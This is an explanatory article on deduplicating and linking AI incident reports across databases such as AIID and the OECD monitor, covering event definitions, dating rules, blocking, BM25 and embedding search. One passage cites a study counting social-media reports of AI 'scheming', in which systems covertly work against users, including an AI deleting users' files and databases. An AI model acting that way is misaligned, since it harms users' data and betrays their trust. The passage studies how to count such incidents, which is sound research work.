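# Deduplicating and linking AI incident reports

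## AI incident reports and why the same event is recorded more than once

An AI incident report is a document about an event in which an AI system harmed, or nearly harmed, someone or something. Most are news articles, and the rest are court filings, regulators' notices, company disclosures, academic papers and social media posts. Several public databases collect these documents so that engineers, officials and researchers can look up what has gone wrong before. A single failure can lead to dozens of reports that end up in different places. Anyone who wants to count AI failures or spot recurring ones must first work out which reports describe the same event. Doing this within one collection is called deduplication. Linking is a broader term that also covers matching records between databases and connecting separate events that share a cause.

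McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, took two existing systems as models for recording AI failures. Aviation keeps a shared archive of accidents and lesser incidents, and McGregor credits the study of them with part of the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Computer security has the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed weakness a number that everybody can cite. AI had only the lists that a few individuals kept in Google Docs and on GitHub.

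### Who collects the reports

McGregor responded by creating the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs. Volunteers send in articles and other documents, and human editors decide whether each one belongs to an event already in the database or to a new one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles about incidents they happen to come across, though some set up keyword alerts or use machine translation to search foreign-language news.

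The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, collects news reports automatically for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news intelligence service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those that cover the same event. Language models then pick out the clusters that concern harm, or possible harm, from AI.

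Some collections reuse data from others. MIT's incident tracker uses a language model to classify AIID's raw reports, so an event in AIID can also appear in MIT's data even though nobody reported it again.

Companies know more than anyone else about their own failures but publish little about them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to product liability, because plaintiffs' lawyers can demand a frank internal account of a harm and use it in court. Many firms instead keep user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes but aren't labeled as incidents. Governments have also mostly stayed out of incident reporting, apart from narrow legal requirements to report the most serious cases. The public record therefore depends on press coverage, and company or government records are added late or not at all.

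### Reports, records, hazards and variants

AIID's editors separate evidence from events. A report is one source document about an AI failure. An incident record is the database entry that represents one event and groups the reports about it. A hazard, which AIID calls an issue, is a potential harm from an AI system that has not yet led to a harmful event. A variant is a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms.

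In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to add follow-up material, such as a second outlet's article, a lawsuit or a regulator's response, to the existing record as another report. They treat this material as a later stage of the same event. An editor can apply this rule only after recognising that the database already contains the event.

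### How one event becomes many records

On 1 March 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi stopped across a street in Austin, Texas, and briefly blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting. The local emergency medical service (EMS) said the delay had no significant effect on patients. The next day Axios published *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), based on a bystander's video that Waymo and EMS officials confirmed. A week later, Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) added that a police officer had climbed in and driven the car out of the way, and mentioned complaints to the city about 172 incidents involving Waymos since July 2024. CBS Austin then covered a council member's call for a meeting and Waymo's refusal to attend one. In April a local Spectrum news site reported on that meeting, where officials said that as many as five Waymos had blocked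 first responders.

AIID's one record for all this is Incident 1543, *Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Obstructed Ambulance Responding to Austin Mass Shooting* (AI Incident Database, 2026). It contains four of the articles, including the coverage of the meeting. Its editor created it on 18 June, three and a half months after the event.

AIM has two records of the event. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Impedes Emergency Response and Is Shot at During Austin Shootings* (2026) is dated 2 March. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) is dated 28 April, eight weeks later, and is based on coverage of the dispute over the meeting. AIM adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event.

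Some of the repetition occurs because two databases collect reports independently, and much of the remaining repetition occurs because reports of the same event are spread over time. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an incident often appear months or even years afterwards, when first reports give way to analysis and trend stories. Databases add further delays. The *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026) includes among its new entries a wrongful arrest in Maryland that took place in June 2021.

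Late articles are also harder to link to the original event because their focus has usually changed. The first Axios story is about a car and an ambulance, while the Spectrum story is about a public meeting and up to five cars. A person or program comparing the two would have to recognise that both concern the emergency response on 1 March, despite different dates, central figures and numbers of vehicles.

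Some late articles are composite reports, which describe several events or a pattern and so do not belong under any single incident record. AIM's April record seems to be based on at least one of these, because its explanation mentions Waymos that failed to stop for school buses and others that disrupted traffic, as well as the blocked ambulance.

### What the totals count

When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, AIID held 1,460 incidents and AIM held 14,530 entries (9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards). Both have grown since. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026. AIID's numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July, and AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* now lists an Incident 1783. These numbers are not a count of AIID's incidents, because its editors retire the number of any record that turns out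 to duplicate another.

By Mengesha and colleagues' figures, AIM was ten times the size of AIID, or six times excluding hazards. Both databases cover the same world, so the gap comes from how they collect reports, not from how much harm AI does. AIM takes in whatever its software finds in a daily sweep of the news, while AIID includes only what someone noticed and submitted and an editor had time to process.

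AIM and AIID also differ in what they include. AIM's hazard entries for 10 November 2026 include a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI may lead to the loss of about 800,000 jobs over 15 years. Under AIID's guide, editors should leave forecasts out.

AIM also has many more duplicates and composites. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed composite stories and duplicates, three individual cases remained. This is only one heavily reported subject, so the ratio shouldn't be generalized to all of AIM, but it gives an idea of how far the number of entries can exceed the number of events.

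AIID's total is also distorted. The 148 records it added between May and July 2026 include a large group from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurred.

The OECD is similarly careful about AIM, which it labels a "media discourse monitor", and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) analyses the data as media coverage. Even a database free of duplicates would need that caution. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely AI systems are used, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. They add that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a lower bound for most kinds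 of harm.

### Three possible answers

For any two reports there are three possible answers. They describe the same event, or separate events with a shared cause, or unrelated events.

The first Axios story and the Spectrum story describe the same event. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, were separate events with a shared cause, flight-control software that pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. But AIID put both crashes under one number, Incident 3, which had 18 reports by 2020. Unrelated events can also look related. AIM's March record on Austin also covers a second Waymo, which somebody shot at while it was carrying a passenger. The shooting and the other car's failure to clear a street involved the same company and city but had no common cause.

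For other pairs, it is harder to tell whether the events share a cause. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) describes a Waymo that delayed responders for more than three minutes at a fatal gas explosion. This was clearly a different event from the one in Austin, though it involved the same system and a similar harm. In Dallas, a remote dispatcher lost time by asking an officer for identification, which the published accounts of Austin do not mention. A shared cause is plausible, but it remains a guess until someone establishes why each car stayed where it was.

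Separate incidents can also look like duplicates to a hurried reader, as AIID's Incidents 1567 and 1568 do. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot reportedly crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a delivery robot from another company, Coco, reportedly did the same. The Serve robot had failed to detect the glass. If the Coco robot failed in the same way, the crashes would share a cause, but they would still not be variants in AIID's sense because the systems are different.

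### Record linkage and its errors

Record linkage means deciding which records in one or more files refer to the same real-world thing, in this case an event. One possible error is a false merge, which treats two different events as one, as AIM's March record does with the ambulance and the gunfire. The other is a false split, which treats one event as two or more, as AIM's March and April records do with the ambulance.

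Precision and recall measure how well a system links reports. Precision is the share of the system's links that are correct, and recall is the share of the true links that the system made. Each link joins two reports, so a group of three reports contains three links and a group of four contains six.

Suppose ten reports describe four events, A to D. A linkage system leaves one report about A on its own and groups the only report about D with the two about C.

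| Event | Reports | True links | Correct links made | True links missed | Wrong links made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C and D | 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The system made nine links and seven are correct, so its precision is 7/9, or 78%. It found seven of the ten true links, so its recall is 70%. The number of groups can be correct even when some links are wrong. Here the system produced four groups, which matches the number of events, because the false split added a group and the false merge removed one.

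Simple accuracy would be a poor substitute for these measures. Ten reports form 45 pairs, and in 35 of those pairs the reports describe different incidents. A system that never linked anything would classify about 78% of the pairs correctly but have a recall of zero.

A linkage system works in roughly this order. Its designers first define what counts as one event. The system then looks for candidate pairs, which are records similar enough to compare closely. AIID's 5,866 submissions alone would form about 17 million pairs, so most systems use blocking, which limits comparisons to records that share some feature, such as the company or the month. Next the system scores each candidate pair, often by adding up match weights, numbers that express how strongly agreement or disagreement on a field counts for or against a match. It links pairs that score above one threshold, rejects those below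 a lower one, and sends the rest to clerical review, where a person judges them. It then gathers the linked reports into groups, one for each event. Grouping takes some care because a composite report can match two unrelated articles. Finally, the system matches its incident records against other databases and against company and official files, and its operators undo earlier links when new reports show them to be wrong.

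## What counts as the same event

Whether two reports describe the same event depends on where an analyst decides that event begins and ends. The first articles about the blocked ambulance in Austin described one stopped car, while later coverage mentioned up to five cars and complaints about 172 incidents. An analyst who treats each stopped car as an event would need up to five records, while one who treats the emergency response as the event would need only one. An analyst interested in how Waymo disrupts Austin's streets might add many of the 172 incidents to that single record.

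The Waymo that delayed crews at the gas explosion in Dallas was in a different city and on a different day from the Austin event, so no sensible rule would count the two as the same event. But the facts about Austin don't determine whether each car or the whole emergency counts as one event. The rule for AI failures is therefore partly a convention, and anyone who matches reports has to know which convention applies.

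### AIID's rule for later reports

In version 2 of AIID's guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor define an incident as one event or "traceable episode" in which an AI system allegedly played a meaningful part in causing harm or nearly causing it. Follow-up reports go in the existing record, including those that add victims, correct the figures, or cover a lawsuit, recall, regulator's findings or apology.

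In their example, which is close to the Austin case, a local report describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator later publishes a notice that it is investigating the obstruction. The editor adds the notice to the existing record because the database already contains that event. The rule sets no time limit, so a court judgment five years later would go into the same record. Without such a rule, an event that led to a lawsuit and a recall could count three times, while an equally harmful one that led to neither would count once.

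Editors need to know more than the type of document to apply the rule. A recall notice usually responds to known crashes, but it may also be the first public evidence of undocumented crashes, which need new records. If an editor cannot tell whether a report describes a known event, Atherton and McGregor advise keeping the report and asking for a review rather than guessing. They call their rules defaults, so editors may depart from a rule where following it to the letter would make a record misleading, hard to read or unfair to the evidence. Editors should leave a note if the departure affects the record's boundary or date.

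*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied AIID's rule to records pooled from AIID, AIM and a third public collection, the AIAAIC Repository. The researchers had a language model group the records that described the same incident. After removing AIM entries that reported no actual harm from AI, they arrived at 9,001 incidents. Their instructions to the model were more explicit than the rule about some cases. They told it to group reports of one continuous episode involving the same system and the same company or other actor. They told it not to group repeated occurrences of the same kind, the same harm by different actors, or round-up articles.

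They also told the model to keep records separate when unsure, because a missed merge leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. This rule suits researchers who want to lose as few incidents as possible, but someone worried about inflated totals might reasonably choose to merge uncertain matches.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses social media posts to count incidents of AI scheming, which roughly means that a system covertly works against its users' wishes. To count each underlying incident once, it merges clusters of posts about the same product and the same type of action, such as Claude deleting data, if they fall within 60 days of each other and their wording is similar enough. But if Claude deleted two people's files a month apart and they described it in similar words, the method could count one incident where AIID's rule would count two. The paper acknowledges that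 it may merge distinct incidents.

### Which date an incident gets

Each AIID incident has one date, which is separate from the publication dates of its reports. Atherton and McGregor give editors an order of preference:

| Preference | Date | When editors use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harmful event | A vehicle hits something, or a lawyer files a defective motion |
| 2 | The first harm in a continuing episode | A system makes a long run of discriminatory decisions |
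| 3 | The earliest identifiable event in a bounded series | A source presents many transactions as one operation |
| 4 | A lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation | Nobody can establish when the underlying event took place |
| 5 | The first public report of the harm | The event date is still unknown after a reasonable search |
| 6 | Publication of the source used to set up the record | Last resort |

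The choice affects matching because linkage systems often compare only records with nearby dates. Allmendinger and colleagues found most of their candidate matches by looking for similar records dated within 45 days of each other. The Austin incident dates from 1 March 2026 under AIID's order of preference, but AIM's second record of it is dated 28 April, 58 days later. A 45-day limit would exclude that pair, while the 60-day limit in *Scheming in the wild* would include it.

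Larger gaps are common. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date a database gave it, the database's date was later by a median of 117 days. The middle half of the gaps ran from 5 to 485 days. These gaps are partly an artefact, because when only the year of a harm was known, they dated it to 1 January. Even so, if one database dates an event by its first harm and another by its press coverage, the dates may easily be too far apart for a matching program to compare the records at all.

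When a new article is compared with an existing incident, the article's publication date is being compared with the incident's event date, so a two-year gap is weak evidence against a match if the article is about a trial. A class action can reveal harm that has been going on for years, and Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to let the filing date replace an earlier documented start.

Some reports may have no event date. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items of information that a report to the OECD or a national authority could contain. Only seven are mandatory, including a title, a description and the type of harm. The date of first known occurrence, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed or used it are all optional. A valid report could therefore lack separate entries for the four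 details that would help most in matching it to another, although the submitter might mention them in the description.

### Harm without clear edges

An order of preference for dates works best when something went wrong at a particular moment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 AIID incidents and describes the kinds that are hardest for the database's methods to handle. One of the main examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal has no clear start because it is unclear when the algorithm became part of the decisions. Its end is just as hard to date, because the accusations left families with severe financial burdens and many children went into foster care.

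AIID has one record for the scandal, Incident 101. But each family had its own accusation, with its own date and consequences, so a record for each family would also be defensible. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between these two approaches without claiming to resolve it. A single record is useful for studying how governments come to use faulty systems, while counting the people a system harmed is easier with separate records. The single record also makes matching harder, because it should carry the date of the first documented harm, and a local story about a family accused years later would seem too late to belong to it.

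In other cases there may be no identifiable victims. In AIID's Incident 348, YouTube allegedly recommended more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues are unsure whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm, though they see a considerable danger to society. The harm appears only in a comparison between groups of users, so no single viewing session could serve as the event.

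When Paeth and colleagues wrote, AIID indexed such cases as incidents. The 2026 guide seems stricter. Atherton and McGregor ask whether a source describes a bounded deployment with decisions or transactions that someone could trace. If it offers only a statistical disparity or a general risk, editors should file it as an issue, AIID's term for a hazard, until they can identify the underlying incidents. An editor might therefore classify the YouTube finding differently today. The guide applies to new and actively revised records, and Atherton and McGregor advise against casually rewriting old ones, so the database will probably contain records filed under both conventions for some time.

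Composite reports pose a different problem because they cover separate events but may not distinguish them. Paeth and colleagues point to investigations that group car accidents together without enough detail to tell them apart. AIID's Incident 711, for example, covers a new investigation by US regulators into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. AIID's same-event rule places an investigation with the crashes that led to it, but an editor can follow the rule only if those crashes have records and the report gives enough information to find them.

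A single record may also represent far more harm than others. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM and also had a language model search AIID. The model found 12 matching incidents for 2025 and estimated that they involved between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Six of the 12 were about individual people. Almost all of the estimated harm came from two composite records, one based on OpenAI's figures for users who showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other on a survey of chatbot personas. Deduplication wouldn't have changed this, because the 12 records can all be distinct and still represent very different amounts of harm.

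### Campaigns and their parts

Influence campaigns combine several of these difficulties. They can run for years, cross borders and change their methods, and each fake video or article may be harmful in itself. AIID has a record for Russia's use of AI in campaigns to erode Western support for Ukraine, and another for a single deepfake aimed at Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Paeth and colleagues explain that the deepfake had enough coverage to support its own record. In other cases, journalists had already merged separate events into a larger story and left out the details an editor would need to separate them.

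Atherton and McGregor treat many pieces of content as one incident when a source presents them as one bounded operation with the same actors, infrastructure and objectives. Campaigns with materially different operators, targets or periods get separate records. Relying on the source's presentation gives journalists some influence over what counts as one incident, though Atherton and McGregor also warn editors in their guide not to let a source's headline or rhetoric decide this. An editor can question how a newspaper has framed a campaign, but may have no other evidence about which accounts worked together.

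The 2026 guide also allows separate records for a campaign and one of its parts. The campaign must be a bounded episode, and the part must have a distinct detail that is useful for retrieval, such as a separate date, victim, mechanism or consequence. Editors link the two as related incidents rather than duplicates, and one report may support both records. Editors should not create a record for every post or image.

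Reports and incidents then have a many-to-many relationship, so an incident can have several reports and a report can belong to several incidents. Suppose report X describes a year-long campaign, report Y describes one deepfake from it, and report Z covers both in detail. X and Z belong to the campaign's record, and Y and Z belong to the deepfake's. Z shares an incident with both X and Y, but X and Y don't share one with each other.

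A program that must put every report in exactly one group cannot reproduce this arrangement. If it groups all three reports together, it makes both correct links but also wrongly links X to Y, for a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%. If it groups Z only with X, its precision is 100% but its recall is 50%. Both errors come from the designers' assumption that groups never overlap, which AIID's editors did not share, rather than from a misreading of the reports.

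Under this rule, anyone who adds up AIID's records will count the deepfake twice, once by itself and once as part of the campaign. That is harmless in a search tool, where people should be able to find both records. But an analyst counting separate harms has to choose one level and leave out the other.

### The OECD's "series of events"

The OECD defines an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems directly or indirectly causes harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. This wording covers the Dutch scandal, which a definition limited to sudden accidents would exclude.

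The OECD definition provides a test for whether something is an incident but no rule for counting incidents. The Dutch scandal qualifies as one series of events, and each wrongful accusation also qualifies as an event. AIID has separate records for the two delivery-robot crashes in Chicago, but the OECD's wording would also let someone count them as a single series involving "one or more AI systems". The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) presents this flexibility as intentional, with definitions meant to help countries work together while leaving each free to decide which incidents to address.

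In AIM, software decides what the definition leaves open. According to the OECD, each new event starts as a cluster of news articles. The system finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries and uses a language model to check whether the new event belongs with any of them. If none is similar enough, the event becomes a new entry. An AIM entry is therefore often closer to a burst of news coverage than to an event or a series of events, as with the two entries for the Austin ambulance.

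### Is there one correct grouping?

Some researchers treat whether two reports describe the same incident as a fact to discover. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from the news, a program uses details such as the time, place, people, AI system and cause to predict whether two articles refer to the same real-world incident. This is the usual assumption in record linkage, where two hospital records either belong to the same patient or don't, whatever the reader wants to use them for.

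For many AI failures the assumption is reasonable. The Serve and Coco robots crashed in Chicago two days apart, and anyone who reads the two accounts as one crash is mistaken, whatever their research question. If any grouping were as good as any other, nobody could criticise AIM for recording the Austin ambulance incident twice.

The opposing view is that the right grouping depends on what someone wants to know. Mengesha and colleagues argue that analysts should begin with a precise question that states who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The same harm can raise several valid questions. In their self-harm study, they chose the conversation as the unit and estimated, by extrapolating from OpenAI's figures, that US users had about 4 million harmful conversations of this kind in 2025. AIID has 12 matching incidents for that year, but its editors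 count events that became public rather than individual conversations.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. The question being asked determines the unit, and once the unit is fixed, the facts determine most of the grouping. Reports of a crash at one place and time would be grouped in nearly the same way under any plausible unit, so a single correct grouping seems obvious. The Dutch scandal could count as one event or a very large number, depending on the unit. Even with the unit fixed, two careful editors could group reports differently, because terms in AIID's guide such as "bounded" and "independently useful" require judgment.

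The views matter most when someone evaluates a linkage system. If there is one correct grouping, testers need a single answer key, and every departure from it is an error. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) has its system link new reports to incidents already in AIID, so the editors' existing records become the answer key. This is a sensible test for a tool meant to help those editors, but it also treats their conventions, and any mistakes they made, as correct.

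AIID's Incident 3, which combines the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes, shows how much the definition of an event can affect measured recall. It had 18 reports by 2020, which form 153 pairs. Suppose nine reports were about the crash in Indonesia and nine about the one in Ethiopia. A system that separated the crashes perfectly would link the 72 pairs of reports about the same crash and leave the other 81 pairs unlinked. Its recall would be 47% against AIID's record and 100% against an answer key with a separate record for each crash.

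If the grouping depends on the question, testers have to state their grouping rule first and use an answer key that follows it. A high score against AIID's records would be good evidence that a system can help AIID's editors, but much weaker evidence that it can count victims or crashes. Testers would also need to distinguish errors from differences in unit. Grouping the Serve and Coco crashes together is an error when the unit is a single crash, but a system that gives each Dutch family its own record may be using a smaller unit than the answer key.

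If editors record events at the finest level the evidence supports and note which events are parts of larger ones, analysts can combine the smaller events to answer different questions. AIID's links between related incidents help with this, but two incidents may be related because they share an actor, a mechanism or a lawsuit, so a link alone doesn't establish that one is part of the other. If the only source is an investigation that groups a dozen crashes together, editors cannot record the crashes separately until someone publishes the details.

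## Finding candidate matches

A collection of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The AIID submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted form 17,202,045 pairs, and a person who spent 30 seconds comparing each pair would need about 70 years of full-time work. Software is much faster, but doubling the size of a collection roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The 264,776 news reports in *RiskNet* form about 35 billion pairs.

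Comparing every pair also creates more chances for error. A program that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a thousand would make about 17,000 wrong links among AIID's submissions. Most linkage systems therefore start with a fast search for candidate pairs, then compare only those pairs in detail.

An editor with one new article has an easier job, because they only need to compare it with the existing incident records. AIID had 1,460 records at the time, and checking them all at 30 seconds each would still take 12 hours.

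### Blocking on shared details

*Evaluating Blocking Biases in Entity Matching* (2024) gives an example with three blocks, or groups of records that share a feature, which produce 3, 6 and 3 candidate pairs, 12 in total. Blocks of three, four and three records with no overlap would give these numbers. Without blocking, the same ten records would form 45 pairs.

*A Survey of Blocking and Filtering Techniques for Entity Resolution* (2019) defines two measures of how well blocking works. Pair completeness, the recall of this first step, is the share of true matches that blocking keeps. The reduction ratio is the share of all possible comparisons that blocking avoids, which in the example is 1 − 12/45, or 73%. Large collections need a much higher ratio, because even a 99% reduction would leave 172,000 of AIID's pairs to compare.

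Pair completeness, the share of true matches that blocking keeps, limits the whole system's recall. If it is 80%, recall can't exceed 80% however good the later steps are, because they only process the pairs that blocking keeps.

For AI incidents, the obvious features to block on are the date, the company, the AI system and the place. Blocking on any of them can put two reports of the same event in different blocks. Dates are often unreliable. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with company filings, they had only the date under which a database listed the incident.

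Company names vary too. One report may name Instagram and another its owner, Meta. Gupta (2026), in *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem*, studied this problem using US federal contract data in which suppliers declare their parent companies. Some subsidiaries and parents had names with no distinctive word in common, such as Blue Aerospace and its owner HEICO. Seven blocking methods, including ones based on spelling, sound, address and the meaning of names, together found only 6.8% of these links.

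Incident reports contain much more than a company name, so 6.8% is not an estimate of how many AI incidents blocking would find. But a system that blocks on company names would need a list of who owns whom, the kind of outside evidence Gupta recommends. Such lists also contain errors. Gupta could compare the parent company listed in two versions of the federal data for 248 suppliers, and the listed parents were substantively different for 18.5% of them.

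*Scheming in the wild* blocks on the product and the type of action, using fixed lists of 20 products and 17 actions. A first round of grouping had left 809 clusters of posts, and blocking avoided checking all of the roughly 327,000 pairs of clusters. Posts about a product missing from the list could not become candidates at this stage. The blocks could also be too broad, so sharing one is only weak evidence that two reports match. Six posts about Claude deleting data ended up in one group, though they described six different users losing, for example, a database, user accounts and a downloads folder. The researchers separated them by hand.

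Location works well for matching reports about a robotaxi or a delivery robot, but less well for a chatbot, whose user, developer and any court case may be in three different countries.

Missing details also cause lost matches. If a report names no company, blocking on company leaves it out unless the designers compare such reports with all the others or block on another feature too. *RiskNet* keeps an article for matching only if a language model can identify a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place. In a test against human labels, this step kept 76% of the 193 articles that described a concrete incident. The other 24% would not have been available to match.

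### Why systems use several blocks

Designers miss fewer matches when they use several overlapping blocks and compare any two reports that share at least one. The first Axios story about the Austin ambulance appeared on 2 March, and the Spectrum story about the city's meeting appeared in April. Blocking by company and month would therefore separate them, but blocking by company and city puts them together, along with other stories about Waymo in Austin.

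If two blocking rules each miss 20% of the true matches and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. In practice, different rules often miss the same pairs. Gupta's best single method found 72.5% of the parent and subsidiary links, and all seven methods together found 76.2%. If their misses had been independent, the seven would have missed about 0.1% of the links instead of 23.8%.

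Adding blocks also increases the number of pairs to compare. The seven methods produced 13.1 million candidate pairs, 8.5 times as many as blocking on shared words alone. The reduction ratio fell only from 99.98% to 99.80%, because there were 6.5 billion possible pairs.

Extra blocks are more useful when they draw on different evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues first joined records that shared an AIID number or an article's web address, whatever their dates. They then looked for similarly worded records dated within 45 days of each other. For pairs from the two human-edited databases, AIID and AIAAIC, their instructions require closer similarity but set no date limit. A record with the wrong date could still be paired with its match through a shared article or, in the edited databases, through its wording.

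### Searching by text

Blocking needs details in separate fields, but most of the evidence in a news article is in its prose. A text search scores every stored incident by its similarity to the whole article and lists the highest scores first. An editor, or a more careful program, then checks the top few. AIM uses this kind of search to choose the ten entries it checks for each new event.

The older way to score similarity is to count shared words. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a value for every word t in the new report:

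score = Σ IDF(t) × f(t) × (k + 1) / (f(t) + k × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f(t) is the number of times the word t appears in the stored text, L is the length of that text and A is the average length of the stored texts. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so "ambulance" counts for more than "company". The constant k controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula discounts long texts.

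BM25 works poorly when reports use different words for the same thing. For example, one article may describe a robotaxi that blocked paramedics, and another a driverless car that delayed an ambulance.

Sentence embeddings address this problem. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow's tip, with the arrow starting at zero. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. To calculate it, multiply the two lists number by number, add the results and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. The arrows for (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Two arrows that point in exactly the same direction score 1.

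A database can compute and store each incident's embedding in advance, so a new report needs only one run of the embedding model and some quick arithmetic to compare it with the stored incidents. A cross-encoder processes two texts together and scores the pair, so it can compare details directly, but it has to run again for every pair.

An embedding represents a whole article as one list of numbers, so it can lose small but decisive details. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that embedding models can fail to recognise people, organisations or events even in simple cases. For example, articles about the Serve and Coco robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago would probably have similar embeddings, although the company names are enough to tell the crashes apart. Pairing these articles by mistake is tolerable at this stage because a later step can reject the pair.

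### AIID's first search tool

AIID's editors have had an embedding search since 2022, when the database held about 1,600 reports. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson built it as a student project at Oregon State University and describe it in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents* (2022). The tool uses Longformer, a language model designed for long documents, to turn the first 2,000 tokens (roughly 2,000 words) of a report into an embedding. An incident's embedding is the average of its reports' embeddings, and the tool updates it when editors add a report. The tool compares each new submission with these averages and returns the most similar incidents.

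The students tested the tool by leaving out one report at a time and checking whether the tool matched it to the correct incident. It did so about 94% of the time. This test cannot measure how the tool handles incidents with only one report, because leaving that report out leaves nothing to match it to.

Broce and colleagues found that the tool worked less well on short texts and gave odd results for inputs of a few sentences. They also suspected, but had not confirmed, that incidents with few reports were less likely to get high similarity scores. One possible reason is that a single article's embedding reflects its angle and style, which averaging over many articles smooths out. If the bias is real, it could make an incident's second report harder to match, because the incident has only one report to compare it with.

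Averaging can also blur a record that covers different events. The average for Incident 3 would lie between the two Boeing crashes, and the average for the Austin ambulance incident would mix accounts of a blocked street with accounts of a public meeting.

### A larger test on AIID's reports

*Automating AI Failure Tracking*, by Russo, Orlando and colleagues, compares seven search methods on AIID's data from October 2024. After removing hazards, the researchers had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They used 75% of the data for training, 12.5% for validation and 12.5% (475 reports) for testing. Each method ranked the incidents by how similar their titles and descriptions were to those of each test report.

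The methods included BM25, a version of BM25 with extra search terms generated by the language model T5, two cross-encoders and three embedding models. The researchers trained the cross-encoders and embedding models further on AIID's reports. The table gives the share of test reports for which the correct incident was among the top three, five or ten results.

| Method | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
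| BM25 | 58.4% | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| BM25 with T5 | 70.4% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Cross-encoder (quora-roberta-base) | 51.3% | 61.7% | 74.1% |
| Cross-encoder (ms-marco-MiniLM-L4-v2) | 66.6% | 74.4% | 83.7% |
| Embeddings (multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1) | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Embeddings (all-mpnet-base-v2) | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Embeddings (multi-qa-MiniLM-L6-cos-v1) | 98.2% | 98.7% | 99.0% |

An editor who checked three suggestions would miss the correct incident for about 9 of the 475 reports with the best model, compared with almost 200 with BM25.

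Most of the difference may come from embeddings being better at this task, but some could come from the extra training, which BM25 did not get. BM25 has done better elsewhere. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), a competition to match social media posts with existing fact-checks, used it as a baseline partly because it had been competitive in earlier work, especially within a single language.

The first result matters more than the top three if nobody checks the list. The researchers also report the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a method 1 point for putting the correct incident first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The best model averaged 0.963 over the top three, which means it put the correct incident first for 94% to 95% of the reports. That is about the same as the 94% reported for the 2022 tool. The two tests used different data and procedures, so the similar figures don't establish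 that the models are equally good, and progress since 2022 is hard to judge.

Titles alone were much less useful, with the best model placing the correct incident in its top three for 77.2% of reports. Description length made little difference. Results were slightly better for reports with descriptions shorter than the median (98.9%) than for the rest (97.3%), so the 2022 tool's weakness on short texts did not appear here.

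### New events and familiar incidents

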